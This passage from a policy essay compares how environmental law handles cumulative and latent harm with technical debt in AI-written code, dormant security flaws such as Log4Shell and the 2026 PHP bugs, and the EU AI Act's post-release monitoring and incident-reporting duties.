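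The Court also held that the Commission didn't have to prove the Irish rules had been abused. The flaw was in their wording, so the Commission could act before they caused harm, especially under a policy meant to prevent pollution at source. This matters for latent harm, because the damage may take decades to appear.

The Commission lost on one point, which concerned sheep farming. It claimed that intensive grazing was degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. Ireland argued that it would be absurd to make a farmer seek consent for every increase in the flock. The Court accepted that sheep farming had grown "in an unrestrained fashion" with the help of subsidies, but found that the Commission had not shown that keeping more sheep was a "project" under the directive.

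### Project splitting

Project splitting means dividing one large development into pieces that each stay below a threshold. If the threshold is 70 hectares, a developer who wants 200 hectares of forest can apply for three plots of about 67 hectares each.

Ireland had a rule to stop owners from avoiding assessment by simply splitting a large planting into smaller ones. It counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But an owner who planted 17 hectares every year would never have more than 68 hectares counted, which was below the threshold for assessment, and would have planted 510 after thirty years. The rule also counted only one applicant's trees, so ten neighbours could plant 69 hectares each and create a 690-hectare forest with no assessment, even if none of them intended to evade the rule.

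The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act stop a provider from dividing a recruitment tool into harmless-looking modules. This corresponds to the Irish rule that added together one applicant's plantings. The guidelines have no equivalent rule for many separate providers whose small effects add up, or for one provider whose effects build up slowly.

### Could the Irish case be used against the AI Act?

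The AI Act also exempts whole classes of systems in advance, and nobody has to show that all the minimal-risk systems together are unlikely to do significant harm.

But Ireland lost because it had broken a higher rule, the directive's general duty to assess any project likely to have significant effects. The AI Act has no such general duty for AI systems, and the EU legislature wrote the Act's tiers itself. A challenger would therefore have to rely on the EU treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights, where the Court usually gives the legislature wide discretion.

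The precedent would be more useful against the Commission. Article 6 of the AI Act lets it change the conditions under which a listed system may leave the high-risk tier, as long as this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. If the Commission added a condition that released thousands of systems, each harmless alone, the court could consider their combined effect, as it did with the bogs.

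Gradual growth, as with the sheep, would remain a problem. A chatbot that grows from one million users to fifty million is more like a growing flock than a new project, so the law may never require a new review unless the chatbot's design changes.

Winning in court also changed less in practice than one might expect. Ireland amended its rules, lowering the thresholds for peat and forestry according to a summary by the UN's food agency, FAO, but enforcement didn't follow. On 4 June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* announced a new case over peat cutting without assessments, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat extraction* (2026) reports that unlicensed commercial operators export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million.

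Large sites were easier to control. The state-owned company stopped cutting, and court action by Ireland's environmental agency closed a few other big operators. In 2024, the agency sent files on 38 smaller sites to seven local councils, and none of the councils took enforcement action. Several said they lacked the planning staff, lawyers or money for long cases. Rules that cover small sources have little effect if the responsible authority lacks the resources to enforce them.

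### Setting a total and dividing it

An assessment can show that a river is overloaded without doing anything about it. The US Clean Water Act goes further. When a body of water fails to meet its quality standard, the state, or the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), must work out the most pollution it can receive and still meet the standard. The regulators call this the total maximum daily load, and the formula is

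total load = point sources + diffuse sources + margin of safety.

Point sources, such as sewage works, release pollution through a pipe, while diffuse sources, such as farmland, release it over a wide area. The margin of safety allows for mistakes in the calculation.

In the example above, the river can absorb 100 tonnes. If the regulator keeps 10 in reserve, it has 90 to share out:

| | Expected load (tonnes) | Allowed load (tonnes) |
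|---|---|---|
| Sewage works, including the new estate | 38 | 30 |
| Farms, including the new one | 64 | 60 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
| Total | 102 | 100 |

The sewage works have to cut 8 tonnes and the farms 4. The new farm can no longer argue that its one tonne makes no difference, because the 201 farms are now allowed an average of only about 0.3 tonnes each. It must pollute less, or another farm must cut its own pollution to make up the difference.

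The regulator needs to know how much pollution the river can bear and roughly how much comes from each source, but it doesn't have to prove which farm killed which fish. It also has to decide how to divide the cuts among farms, which is not a purely scientific question. Cutting every farm's pollution by the same percentage rewards those that polluted most in the past, while giving every farm the same limit in tonnes penalizes large farms that produce more food.

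### The Chesapeake Bay

The best-known attempt at this is in the Chesapeake Bay on the American east coast, which fertiliser, manure and sewage overload in the same way as the river. In December 2010, the EPA limited the Bay to 185.9 million pounds of nitrogen, 12.5 million pounds of phosphorus and 6.45 billion pounds of sediment a year. This required cutting nitrogen and phosphorus by about a quarter and sediment by about a fifth. The EPA divided the limits among six states and the District of Columbia, which had until 2025 to put the necessary measures in place.

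Farm groups sued, arguing that the EPA could set a total but not dictate how to divide it. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2015.

The sewage works met their 2025 target about ten years early. The states as a whole fell short. By 2023, they had met the sediment target, but their measures were enough for only a little over half of the nitrogen cuts and about two-thirds of the phosphorus cuts. Less than a third of the Bay's tidal waters met the quality standards. In December 2025, the states and the EPA adopted a revised agreement that gives them until 2040.

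The gap exists mainly because federal law requires sewage works to hold permits but exempts most run-off from fields. The EPA could assign farms a share of the total but could not directly make each farm keep to it, so the states relied largely on subsidies and persuasion.

Even the reported progress is partly an estimate. The states report measures such as strips of trees along streams, and a computer model calculates how much pollution these should prevent. In 2023, the programme's scientific advisers warned that measures on farms were probably achieving less than the model assumed. This is hard to check because nitrogen can take years or decades to travel through groundwater to the Bay.

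Pollution in the Bay fell while the region's population grew, and the sources under firm control met their share. This record doesn't show that total limits fail, but it does show that a limit works only as far as the authority can reach the people it covers.

### Adding up different exposures

Tonnes of nitrogen are easy to add because they are all the same substance. Toxicologists have to add up exposures to different chemicals, some of them far more poisonous than others. They do it by comparing each exposure with its own safe level:

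hazard index = exposure 1 / safe level 1 + exposure 2 / safe level 2 + …

Suppose a child takes in five pesticides, each at 30% of its safe level. Each passes its own test, but the hazard index is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, and anything above 1 calls for a closer look.

The sum makes sense if the chemicals cause harm in the same way. Organophosphates, a group of insecticides, all block the same enzyme in the nervous system, so a little of each acts like a larger dose of one. Since 1996, American law has required the EPA to consider pesticides with a common mechanism together. The index can exaggerate the danger when chemicals act on different organs, and understate it when one chemical makes another more toxic.

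The index works best for screening, and a high score is a reason to investigate. A score of 1.5 doesn't mean that the child has a 50% higher risk, or any particular risk, because regulators set safe levels well below the dose that caused harm in tests, with more caution for some than for others.

EU law on pesticide residues also requires regulators to consider cumulative effects once methods for assessing them are available. The European Food Safety Authority published its first two assessments in 2020, covering effects on the thyroid and the nervous system. It concluded, with varying degrees of certainty, that the combined residues in Europeans' food stayed below the level that would trigger regulatory action.

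The wider debate concerns industrial chemicals, for which nobody knows all the combinations that people encounter. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the European Commission suggested a "mixture assessment factor". Regulators would divide each chemical's safe level by a fixed number to leave room for the others. With a factor of 5, a company could use only a fifth of a chemical's safe level, so five chemicals at their maximum would give an index of 1.

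Supporters like the factor because it works without a complete list of exposures. Chemical manufacturers object that a few substances usually cause most of the combined risk, so a general factor would burden many harmless ones. Both could be right, because the best factor depends on how many chemicals contribute substantially. If ten did, a factor of 5 would still allow an index of 2. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not proposed the necessary change to the law.

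### Refusing a permit because of the total

New Jersey's environmental justice law of 2020 ties permit decisions to the combined burden from many sources. Detailed rules took effect in 2023. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including incinerators, landfills and large sewage works, in communities with high proportions of low-income, minority or non-English-speaking households.

A company that wants to build there must report the burdens that residents already bear, such as polluted air and heavy traffic, and hold a public hearing. If the new facility would leave the community with a worse combined burden than comparable places, the state must refuse the permit, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest in that community. If an existing facility wants to expand or renew its permit, the state can impose conditions but cannot refuse.

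This is much stronger than NEPA, under which an agency may find that the total is harmful and approve the project anyway. It also needs less science than the Chesapeake limits, because the state compares one community with others instead of calculating how much pollution a person can bear. Its weakness is its treatment of existing facilities, which are usually the main source of pollution in a heavily polluted place.

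### What would a limit on AI add up?

Time is the obvious unit for a ceiling on chatbot use, but it measures the dose poorly. A limit on total hours would cover the teenager who spends an hour every evening on each of four platforms. It would also treat asking an AI for answers the same as asking for hints, though in the experiments on learning, the damage came mostly from asking for answers. A hazard index for chatbots couldn't be calculated either, because it divides each exposure by a safe level, and nobody has established one.

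Some other units would work better, each for one kind of harm.

**Share of decisions.** In the earlier hiring example, ten employers who shared one model all rejected the same 500 of 1,000 applicants. If a regulator let each model serve at most two of the ten employers, and five models each rejected half the applicants independently, all ten employers would reject only about 31 of the same applicants (1,000 × 0.5^5). Regulators could measure each model's share of decisions, since employers know whose software they use. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. And if the number of jobs is fixed, the rule would mostly change who misses out, as Hedden and Raghavan argue.

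A benefits ministry could cap the wrongful refusals caused by all its software at 500 a year, hold back 50 as a safety margin, and divide the rest among its summarising tool, fraud detector and chatbot. Staff would estimate the total by rereading a random sample of refused claims without AI. This is close to the formula used to limit water pollution, and the ministry already controls every source. The objection is moral, because each wrongly refused claimant has a right to the money, whereas a limit on nitrogen only has to control the total reaching a river. A quota could also make the first 500 refusals look acceptable. The ministry would have to use the cap as a warning and still correct every mistake it found.

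To protect doctors' skills, a hospital could set a minimum amount of unaided work, for example by having every doctor do a fifth of their colonoscopies without AI software. The minimum would apply to all AI tools together, so it would hold even if a doctor used four products from four companies, and the hospital wouldn't have to work out how much each product contributes to the loss of skill. If the software does find more growths, doctors would miss more of them in patients examined without it. Nobody yet knows whether a fifth would be enough to preserve the skill.

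### Who would hold the total?

In these last examples, someone already has authority over all the sources, as a ministry does over its offices or a hospital over its wards, but no one has that authority over the public's everyday use of chatbots. National market surveillance authorities examine systems one at a time, and providers of minimal-risk systems don't have to tell them how many users they have. User counts under the Digital Services Act cover only one service at a time. A limit on total use would therefore have to begin with a duty to report use, much as the states around the Chesapeake Bay had to estimate the pollution from every source before anyone could divide the load.

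Companies that run chatbots on their own computers resemble sewage works, since a regulator can identify them and measure their output. Models that anyone can download and run at home are more like the farms. If a ceiling restricted the companies, some users would switch to downloaded models, where nobody could count them.

Proposals for AI have borrowed parts of this approach. In *Data Pollution* (2019), the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar suggested controlling the public harms of data collection with the tools of environmental law, including taxes, liability and limits on quantity. His proposal covers the misuse of personal data but not the effects of long-term use of AI. Miotti and Wasil proposed an international cap on computing power in 2023, but it would apply to the training of each advanced model and wouldn't count the total effects of the models' use.

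A total limit would take away companies' excuse that similar models are already on the market, because each competitor's release would leave less room for everyone else. The regulator also wouldn't have to prove which company's product had harmed which person, which may be impossible for slow harms.

For most slow harms, though, the case against capping the total is currently stronger than the case for it. The EPA could set a limit for the Chesapeake Bay because scientists knew roughly how much nitrogen the water could take. No one knows how much AI-written text, advice or companionship a society can absorb, and some of it may not be harmful at any level. A cap set too low would deprive people of tutoring, medical information and other benefits. Allocating the total by current use would also give most of it to today's largest companies. Governments should be especially reluctant to ration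 conversation and writing, because a government that can limit how much people ask a machine could easily begin to control what they ask.

The idea behind the mixture assessment factor would be easier to transfer, because it requires no running total. If surveys showed that teenagers usually divide their evenings among four services, regulators could require each provider to show that its design is safe for a teenager who spends four times as long there as the provider's own records suggest. Providers could test this before anyone agreed on an overall limit, and each would have to account for the time teenagers spend on the other three services.

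## Tracking deferred costs in software and machine-learning systems

A programmer in a hurry may copy a block of code instead of writing one version that two parts of the program can share. The program works and customers notice nothing, but anyone who later changes one copy has to remember the other. Software engineers call the future cost of such shortcuts technical debt. A software company, unlike the regulators of a river, usually controls every source of the debt in its own program, but the debt still builds up.

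### Cunningham's loan

Ward Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared releasing a first version of code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up the work if programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. The principal is the work of rewriting, and the interest is the extra time that everyone spends on "not-quite-right code" until the rewrite is done. Cunningham warned that this burden could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

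Suppose a shortcut saves a team 10 days but adds half a day to each of the next 40 changes. The balance is

10 − 40 × 0.5 = −10 days.

If a shortcut delivers a feature ten days early but adds half a day to each later change, the team breaks even at the twentieth change and loses time after that. At 20 changes a year, the shortcut still looks like a good decision at the end of the first year. By the second year, the programmer who took it may have moved to another job. That programmer's manager saw the feature arrive early, whereas colleagues lose half a day here and there.

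If a shortcut adds half a day to each change and the rewrite takes 12 days, the rewrite saves time only while more than 24 changes remain. For a program expected to retire after 40 changes, the team should do it before the sixteenth change. If the team waits a year, too few changes will remain to justify the rewrite. But programs often outlive their plans, and over 200 changes the same shortcut would add 100 days of work.

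Small shortcuts also add up. If thirty of them each add ten minutes to a change, the change takes five hours longer, even though no single shortcut would justify a meeting.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham complains that people misread his metaphor and says he never favoured writing code poorly. He meant that programmers should write clean code that reflects what they currently understand, then revise it as they learn more. Most engineers now also use "technical debt" for deliberate shortcuts.

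The comparison with a loan has limits. According to *Technical Debt*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, teams that neglect quality to save time can end up delivering later than if they had done the work properly, and this happens within weeks rather than months. The interest also depends on how often the code changes, whereas a lender sets the rate on a loan. A shortcut in code that nobody changes causes almost no extra work, while the same shortcut in the most frequently changed code causes some every day.

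### Hidden debt in machine learning

Some of the technical debt in a machine-learning system lies in its data, where the usual tools for checking code don't detect it. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that such systems are quick to build and expensive to maintain. They wrote from experience as engineers at Google and gave no figures for how common each problem is.

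**Entangled inputs** cause cumulative harm. A model weighs all its inputs together, so a change to one can alter how much it relies on the others. Suppose a model predicts delivery times from distance, weather and each driver's past speed. If the company switches to a weather service that reports less rain, the retrained model may rely more on the drivers' records, and drivers on wet routes may begin to look slow. After many small changes like this, it becomes hard to predict what the next one will do. Combining several models doesn't remove the problem. Sculley and colleagues point out that improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the others.

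Data dependencies in machine-learning systems are often hidden. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" gives the example of a company that changes its product numbers and leaves both the old and new numbers in a model to ease the transition. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the predictions for those products go wrong. Even correcting an input can make predictions worse if the model has adjusted to values that were always slightly too high.

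**Undeclared users** of a model's output create a risk of both slow and cumulative harm. Suppose a bank's fraud team saves a risk score for each customer in a shared file, and a colleague in lending starts using the scores to set credit limits. No problem appears until the fraud team recalibrates its model, and then thousands of credit limits change for no apparent reason. The risk also grows with each new team that uses the file. This affects the model's risk tier because Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The lending team has therefore moved the model towards a high-risk use without the knowledge of the people who classified it.

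Hidden feedback loops can build up over time and link systems at different companies. On a shopping site, one system may choose the products and another the reviews shown beside them. When one improves, customers click differently, and the other learns from those clicks. Sculley and colleagues suggest that two investment companies' trading models could influence each other in the same way through the market. Neither company could find such a loop by testing its own model, and gradual loops are the hardest to detect.

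Code from old experiments can also remain in a program long after everyone has forgotten it. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly. Each leftover experiment is a small burden on its own, but engineers can't test every combination of them.

### What AI-written code does to a project

AI assistants can write code much faster than people, so they could also add technical debt much faster. The most useful studies follow projects for months and compare them with similar projects that don't use an assistant.

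Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2025 for Cursor, an AI coding tool. They compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted it with about 1,400 similar projects that had not. The adopters added far more code in the first two months, but then the advantage faded. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and a standard measure of complexity by about 40%, and both stayed higher. Further analysis suggested that the added complexity and warnings slowed later work, which is what Cunningham meant by interest. However, projects chose whether to adopt Cursor, so something else about them may have changed at the same time. Larger programs also tend to have more warnings, so the extra code may explain part of that rise.

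Much of this burden seems to fall on experienced programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was introduced. Output rose mainly among less experienced contributors, while core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. A company that tracked only total output would have recorded a gain and missed the effect on its core developers.

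*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examined 302,600 code changes that AI assistants made in 6,299 projects, identified the technical debt each change introduced, and checked whether it remained in the latest version. It concludes that AI assistants bring hidden maintenance costs. The analysis does not yet cover poor overall design, missing documentation or weak tests, which can be among the most expensive forms of debt. Counting problems in AI-written code also can't show that it is worse than human code, which has many problems too.

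Some of the evidence on code duplication comes from GitClear, which sells code-analysis tools. It reported that copied lines rose from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024. The rise coincided with the spread of AI assistants, but the figures have no comparison group, so hiring, layoffs or a change in the mix of projects could also explain it.

In 2025, Shivani Shukla and colleagues tested what happens to security when a model repeatedly revises its own code. They started with working samples and asked for one improvement after another. After five rounds, the number of critical security flaws had risen by 37.6%. Programmers would normally check the code between rounds, so the result is more a warning about unsupervised use than an estimate of what happens in companies.

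The best evidence on the other side is a controlled experiment that Markus Borg and colleagues published in 2025. Some programmers added a feature to a web application with AI and others did so without it. New participants were then randomly assigned one of the resulting versions to extend without AI. This design comes very close to directly measuring the extra work that code leaves for later programmers. With 151 participants, nearly all professionals, the researchers found no significant difference. The code from AI users was, if anything, slightly quicker to extend.

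These results need not conflict. Borg and colleagues tested one feature in one program, while He and colleagues followed whole projects through many changes. AI-written code could be as good as human code line for line and still cause debt to pile up, because there is more of it. Suppose a team creates 10 days of future repair work each month and completes 8, so its backlog grows by 24 days a year. If AI doubles the amount of code, and the quality and the time for repairs stay the same, the team creates 20 days of repair work a month and still completes 8. The backlog then grows by 144 days a year, six times as fast.

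The backlog would shrink if AI made repairs cheap enough, and there is some evidence that it can. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Repairing a planted flaw is easier than undoing ten years of shortcuts, because the repair is usually small and a test can confirm it. But the models in all these studies were weaker than today's, and a current model might write cleaner code and fix more old code.

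For now, human work limits how quickly repairs reach users, at least in critical software. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language behind much of the web, explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that AI helps its security team sort reports but a person works on every patch. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI has made flaws easier to report, which has added to the team's work.

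### Flaws that lie dormant

A security flaw is the clearest example of a latent problem in software. It can remain in a program for years without slowing anyone down or producing a wrong result, until an attacker finds it.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the free component Log4j, lasted about eight years. Java programs use Log4j to record events, such as failed logins. In 2013, its developers added a feature that let text in a record trigger a request to another computer. They did not foresee that an attacker could type such text into a login form or chat box and make the server download and run the attacker's program. Log4j kept recording events correctly, and companies built it into their products. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, and the developers released a patch on 9 December. Attackers could then break into any unpatched program that recorded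 what strangers typed.

The Log4Shell vulnerability was probably causing no harm in 2018, so measuring harm could not have revealed it. An investigator could have found it only by examining the code and asking how someone might abuse it.

Two PHP flaws that became public in October 2026 may be much older. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) reports that they are thought to affect versions 5 to 8, and version 5 dates from 2004. In the more closely documented flaw, a request that reaches PHP's memory limit at a particular moment can leave behind half-finished data, which PHP later treats as valid. An attacker without a password can use this to run code on the server.

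People came across the problem several times before they understood it. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that reported the flaw, describes a 2020 bug report that said long variables could use up the available memory and leave temporary files behind. The problem seemed harmless. In 2024, PHP underwent its first external security audit in years, and a developer fixing one of its findings noticed the first signs of the memory flaw itself. The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit it but found no way to do so.

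Calif says the bug went unfixed because nobody had proved it could be exploited. The PHP Foundation gives a fuller explanation. Its developers designed several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, made servers easier to crash, or required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, and few of its members understood that part of PHP. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and has since begun allowing majority decisions.

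Calif began its own AI-assisted audit of PHP on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. On 11 August it reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Other laboratories had already examined PHP with AI, and the Foundation had arranged a scan with one of Anthropic's models earlier in the year. Calif's researchers succeeded partly because they knew of a similar flaw from 2004 and asked the right questions. An AI scan that finds no flaws therefore gives limited reassurance.

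Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes the episode as old technological debt "being charged with interest". The comparison is only partly right. In Cunningham's metaphor, interest is steady extra work that a team could notice and add up. A dormant flaw does no harm for twenty years and then a great deal in one week, which is more like living without fire insurance. A team that measures its debt by how much it slows programmers down will not count such a flaw.

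### The rush to patch

The PHP developers released their patches on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks had begun on 17 October and that mass activity followed soon after the release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

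Many servers could not receive the patch because the PHP project repairs only version 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, disclosed a version that no longer gets updates, though not all of these were necessarily vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Their owners may not know that they run PHP, or may have no one left who is willing to change it. A dormant flaw can therefore go on doing harm for years after developers have fixed it.

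In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that organisations rushing to patch flaws found by AI can cause other failures. They cover a run of outages in November. Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 11th, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded US flights for more than four hours on the 13th, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems on the 16th and 17th.

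Of these outages, only the NSA's has a reported link to the PHP patches. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on television that after the patching some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The NSA described the cause as scheduled routine maintenance, which could refer to the same event. The government and most of the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or resulted from a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its failure and blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing only months earlier, over the summer, which makes the failure another small case of latency.

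Servers that are patched slowly stay open to attack, but patching them quickly can take them down. Organisations could reduce both risks by keeping their software current in normal times, since a small update to a recent version is less likely to break something than an update that spans ten years of changes. Owners of old servers avoid that work each year, but they face both risks when they have to patch urgently, as they did in October.

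### How teams keep track

Some teams keep a debt register, a list of known shortcuts with the cost of fixing each one and the cost of leaving it alone. An invented register might contain these entries:

| Shortcut | Days to fix | Extra days per change | Changes a year | Days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled billing code | 12 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Copied code for handling dates | 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
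| Outdated reporting tool | 30 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The team should fix the copied code first, even though it is the least annoying day to day, because the savings will make up for the effort in under four months. That would take more than a year for the billing code and fifteen years for the reporting tool. Without the register, programmers would probably complain most about the reporting tool.

The last column depends on a guess about the future, and the register can list only known shortcuts, so teams also use automatic measures. Some measure the code's complexity, duplication, and test coverage. Others track the work, including how often programmers redo recent changes, how many defects they find, and how long a change waits for approval.

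Evidence on how well such measures predict later costs is mixed. In a study published in 2013, Dag Sjøberg and colleagues hired six programmers to maintain four Java programs that did the same job. They looked at twelve "code smells", patterns that experts regard as signs of poor design. None of the twelve predicted extra effort after the researchers adjusted for the size of each file and the number of changes to it. The sample was small, but the programmers worked for weeks on realistic tasks, and the finding suggests that a simple count of lines provides much of the predictive value of more elaborate measures.

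In 2022, Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg reported much stronger results from 39 commercial programs. Files with the worst scores had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and resolving an issue in them took more than twice as long on average. However, Tornhill founded the company that sells the score, and the worst files may also handle the hardest tasks. Poor scores are a good guide to where problems will occur, but they don't establish how much time cleaner code would save.

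Measures of code miss most of the technical debt that Sculley and colleagues described. To find and limit it, they recommend removing a model's inputs one at a time to see which are unnecessary, restricting access to its output so that nobody can use it unannounced, and keeping a fixed copy of any outside data until someone has checked the new version. Randomising some of a model's decisions helps to show whether it is learning from data that its own decisions have shaped.

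Tracking technical debt doesn't reduce it unless someone does the repairs. Teams commonly reserve a share of their time for this, such as one day in five, so that repairs don't have to compete with new features every week. A fixed share is enough only while repairs keep up with new debt, so a team that adopts an AI assistant should revisit the figure. It may also need to reserve time for work without the assistant if its programmers are losing the skill to spot errors.

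### Where the duties fall

An ordinary coding assistant is a minimal-risk system, yet the code it writes can end up in hospital software, banks and power stations. The usual defence of this classification is that whoever sells the finished product is responsible for it. This is reasonable, because the same line of code may be harmless in a game and dangerous in an infusion pump, and only the pump's maker can test it there. Regulators likewise do not hold makers of keyboards and text editors responsible for what programmers type.

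Tracking by individual companies offers less protection when one AI assistant writes code for thousands of them. If that code routinely handles passwords in a slightly unsafe way, each company may find one minor flaw in its own product, and none will see that the others share it. An attacker who learns of the flaw could use it against all of them. Only the assistant's provider can notice the pattern, and the assistant's risk tier doesn't require the provider to look for it.

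Product law can cover part of the gap. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of connected products to deal with security flaws during a support period that is normally at least five years. This duty applies whether a person or a machine wrote the code. But Log4Shell went undiscovered for about eight years and the PHP flaws perhaps for more than twenty, so a support period can easily end before anyone finds a flaw.

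Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they developed those systems, including which third-party tools they used and how. Regulators could read this to include coding assistants and ask providers to record which parts of a system AI wrote and with which version of the tool. This would take little extra work, since programming teams already log every change to their code. If someone later discovered that one version of an assistant tended to write dangerous code, engineers could use the records to find what it wrote instead of searching every program they own.

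## Monitoring an AI system after release and reporting harm

A record of which AI tool wrote which code is useful only after someone notices a problem. Two articles of the AI Act should help providers and authorities notice problems, but they cover only high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring a system after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious harm.

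### The monitoring plan

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as people use it. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and the provider uses them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

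A duty to monitor a system for its whole lifetime suits slow harm, but the provider has to check only a narrow range of things. The maker of exam-grading software must find out whether the grades are still accurate after five years, but could easily leave out whether teachers who have used it that long can still grade an exam themselves. A strict authority might address this through human oversight requirements, since a teacher who can no longer grade can't check the software either.

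The provider sets all this out in a monitoring plan. Lawmakers originally told the Commission to lay down a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission later proposed replacing the template with guidance. As a compromise, the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let each provider fit the plan to its own organisation. That will make providers' findings hard to combine, for example if one recruitment company records rejections per applicant and another records complaints per employer.

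Formally, both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set their main duties. Until those parts apply, no system counts as high-risk, so providers probably have nothing to report yet. The exemption for older, unchanged systems also covers monitoring. People will have used these systems longest, so harms that take a long time to appear would show up in them first.

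### What providers must report

Article 3(49) calls an incident or malfunction serious if it results, directly or through a chain of events, in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The provider must report once it finds a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several countries. The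 provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 entries on incident reporting and found no rule in 78 of them. Only three provisions combined a deadline with a penalty for missing it, and two of those came from the EU. But the deadline is counted from the day the provider learns of the incident, so it never starts if nobody connects a harm with the system.

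### Does gradual harm count as an incident?

The Act doesn't define the word "incident" by itself, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* does. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 26 September 2025, with a reporting template. Its announcement, *AI Act* (2025), lists early detection of risks as one of the aims. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the guidance still appears to be a draft.

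The draft defines an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as a misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. It defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as described in the provider's documentation. A slow decline in accuracy could therefore qualify. But if a companion chatbot works as designed and its users gradually become dependent on it, there is no deviation to report.

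EU law on medical devices avoids this problem. Its definition of an incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, includes "any undesirable side-effect", which can occur even when a product works perfectly. However, the Commission notes that definitions from other sectors don't apply to the AI Act.

It could still choose a wider reading in the final version. The draft seeks to follow the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wherever possible, and the OECD's definition covers a "circumstance or series of events". Other definitions are much narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes one from AIAAIC, which catalogues AI incidents. It requires "a sudden known or unknown event", so no slow harm could count as an incident.

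The severity of the harm is less of an obstacle. The draft counts chronic illness and serious psychological disease as serious harm to health, and it treats the scale of a harm as relevant to its seriousness. The Commission lists public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among the collective interests that the rule on widespread infringements protects. But an infringement must also be a serious incident before anyone has to report it, so the earlier obstacle still applies to gradual harms to public health.

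Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call slow, cumulative harms "standing conditions". These harms occur continuously at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or single event to isolate.

### A test that thousands of small causes pass

A provider must also decide whether the incident caused the harm. The Commission's draft treats the incident as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it (the "but-for" test). Indirect causes count too. If software misreads a scan and a doctor gives the wrong treatment as a result, the misreading is a cause of the patient's injury.

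The test works for one misread scan, but it fails when a harm has many small causes and no single one is necessary. Suppose a user becomes seriously depressed after exchanging 20,000 messages with a companion chatbot, and 15,000 would have been enough to cause the depression. Removing any single message would not have prevented it, so under the test no message caused the depression, even though the messages together did.

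It would be sensible to ask whether the user would have fallen ill without the chatbot, but the draft applies the test to an incident or malfunction, and there was none. Testing for the chatbot's effect also fails when several products contribute to the harm. If a teenager spends an hour every evening on each of four apps and anything over two hours ruins their sleep, removing one app still leaves three hours. Each provider could truthfully say that its app made no difference.

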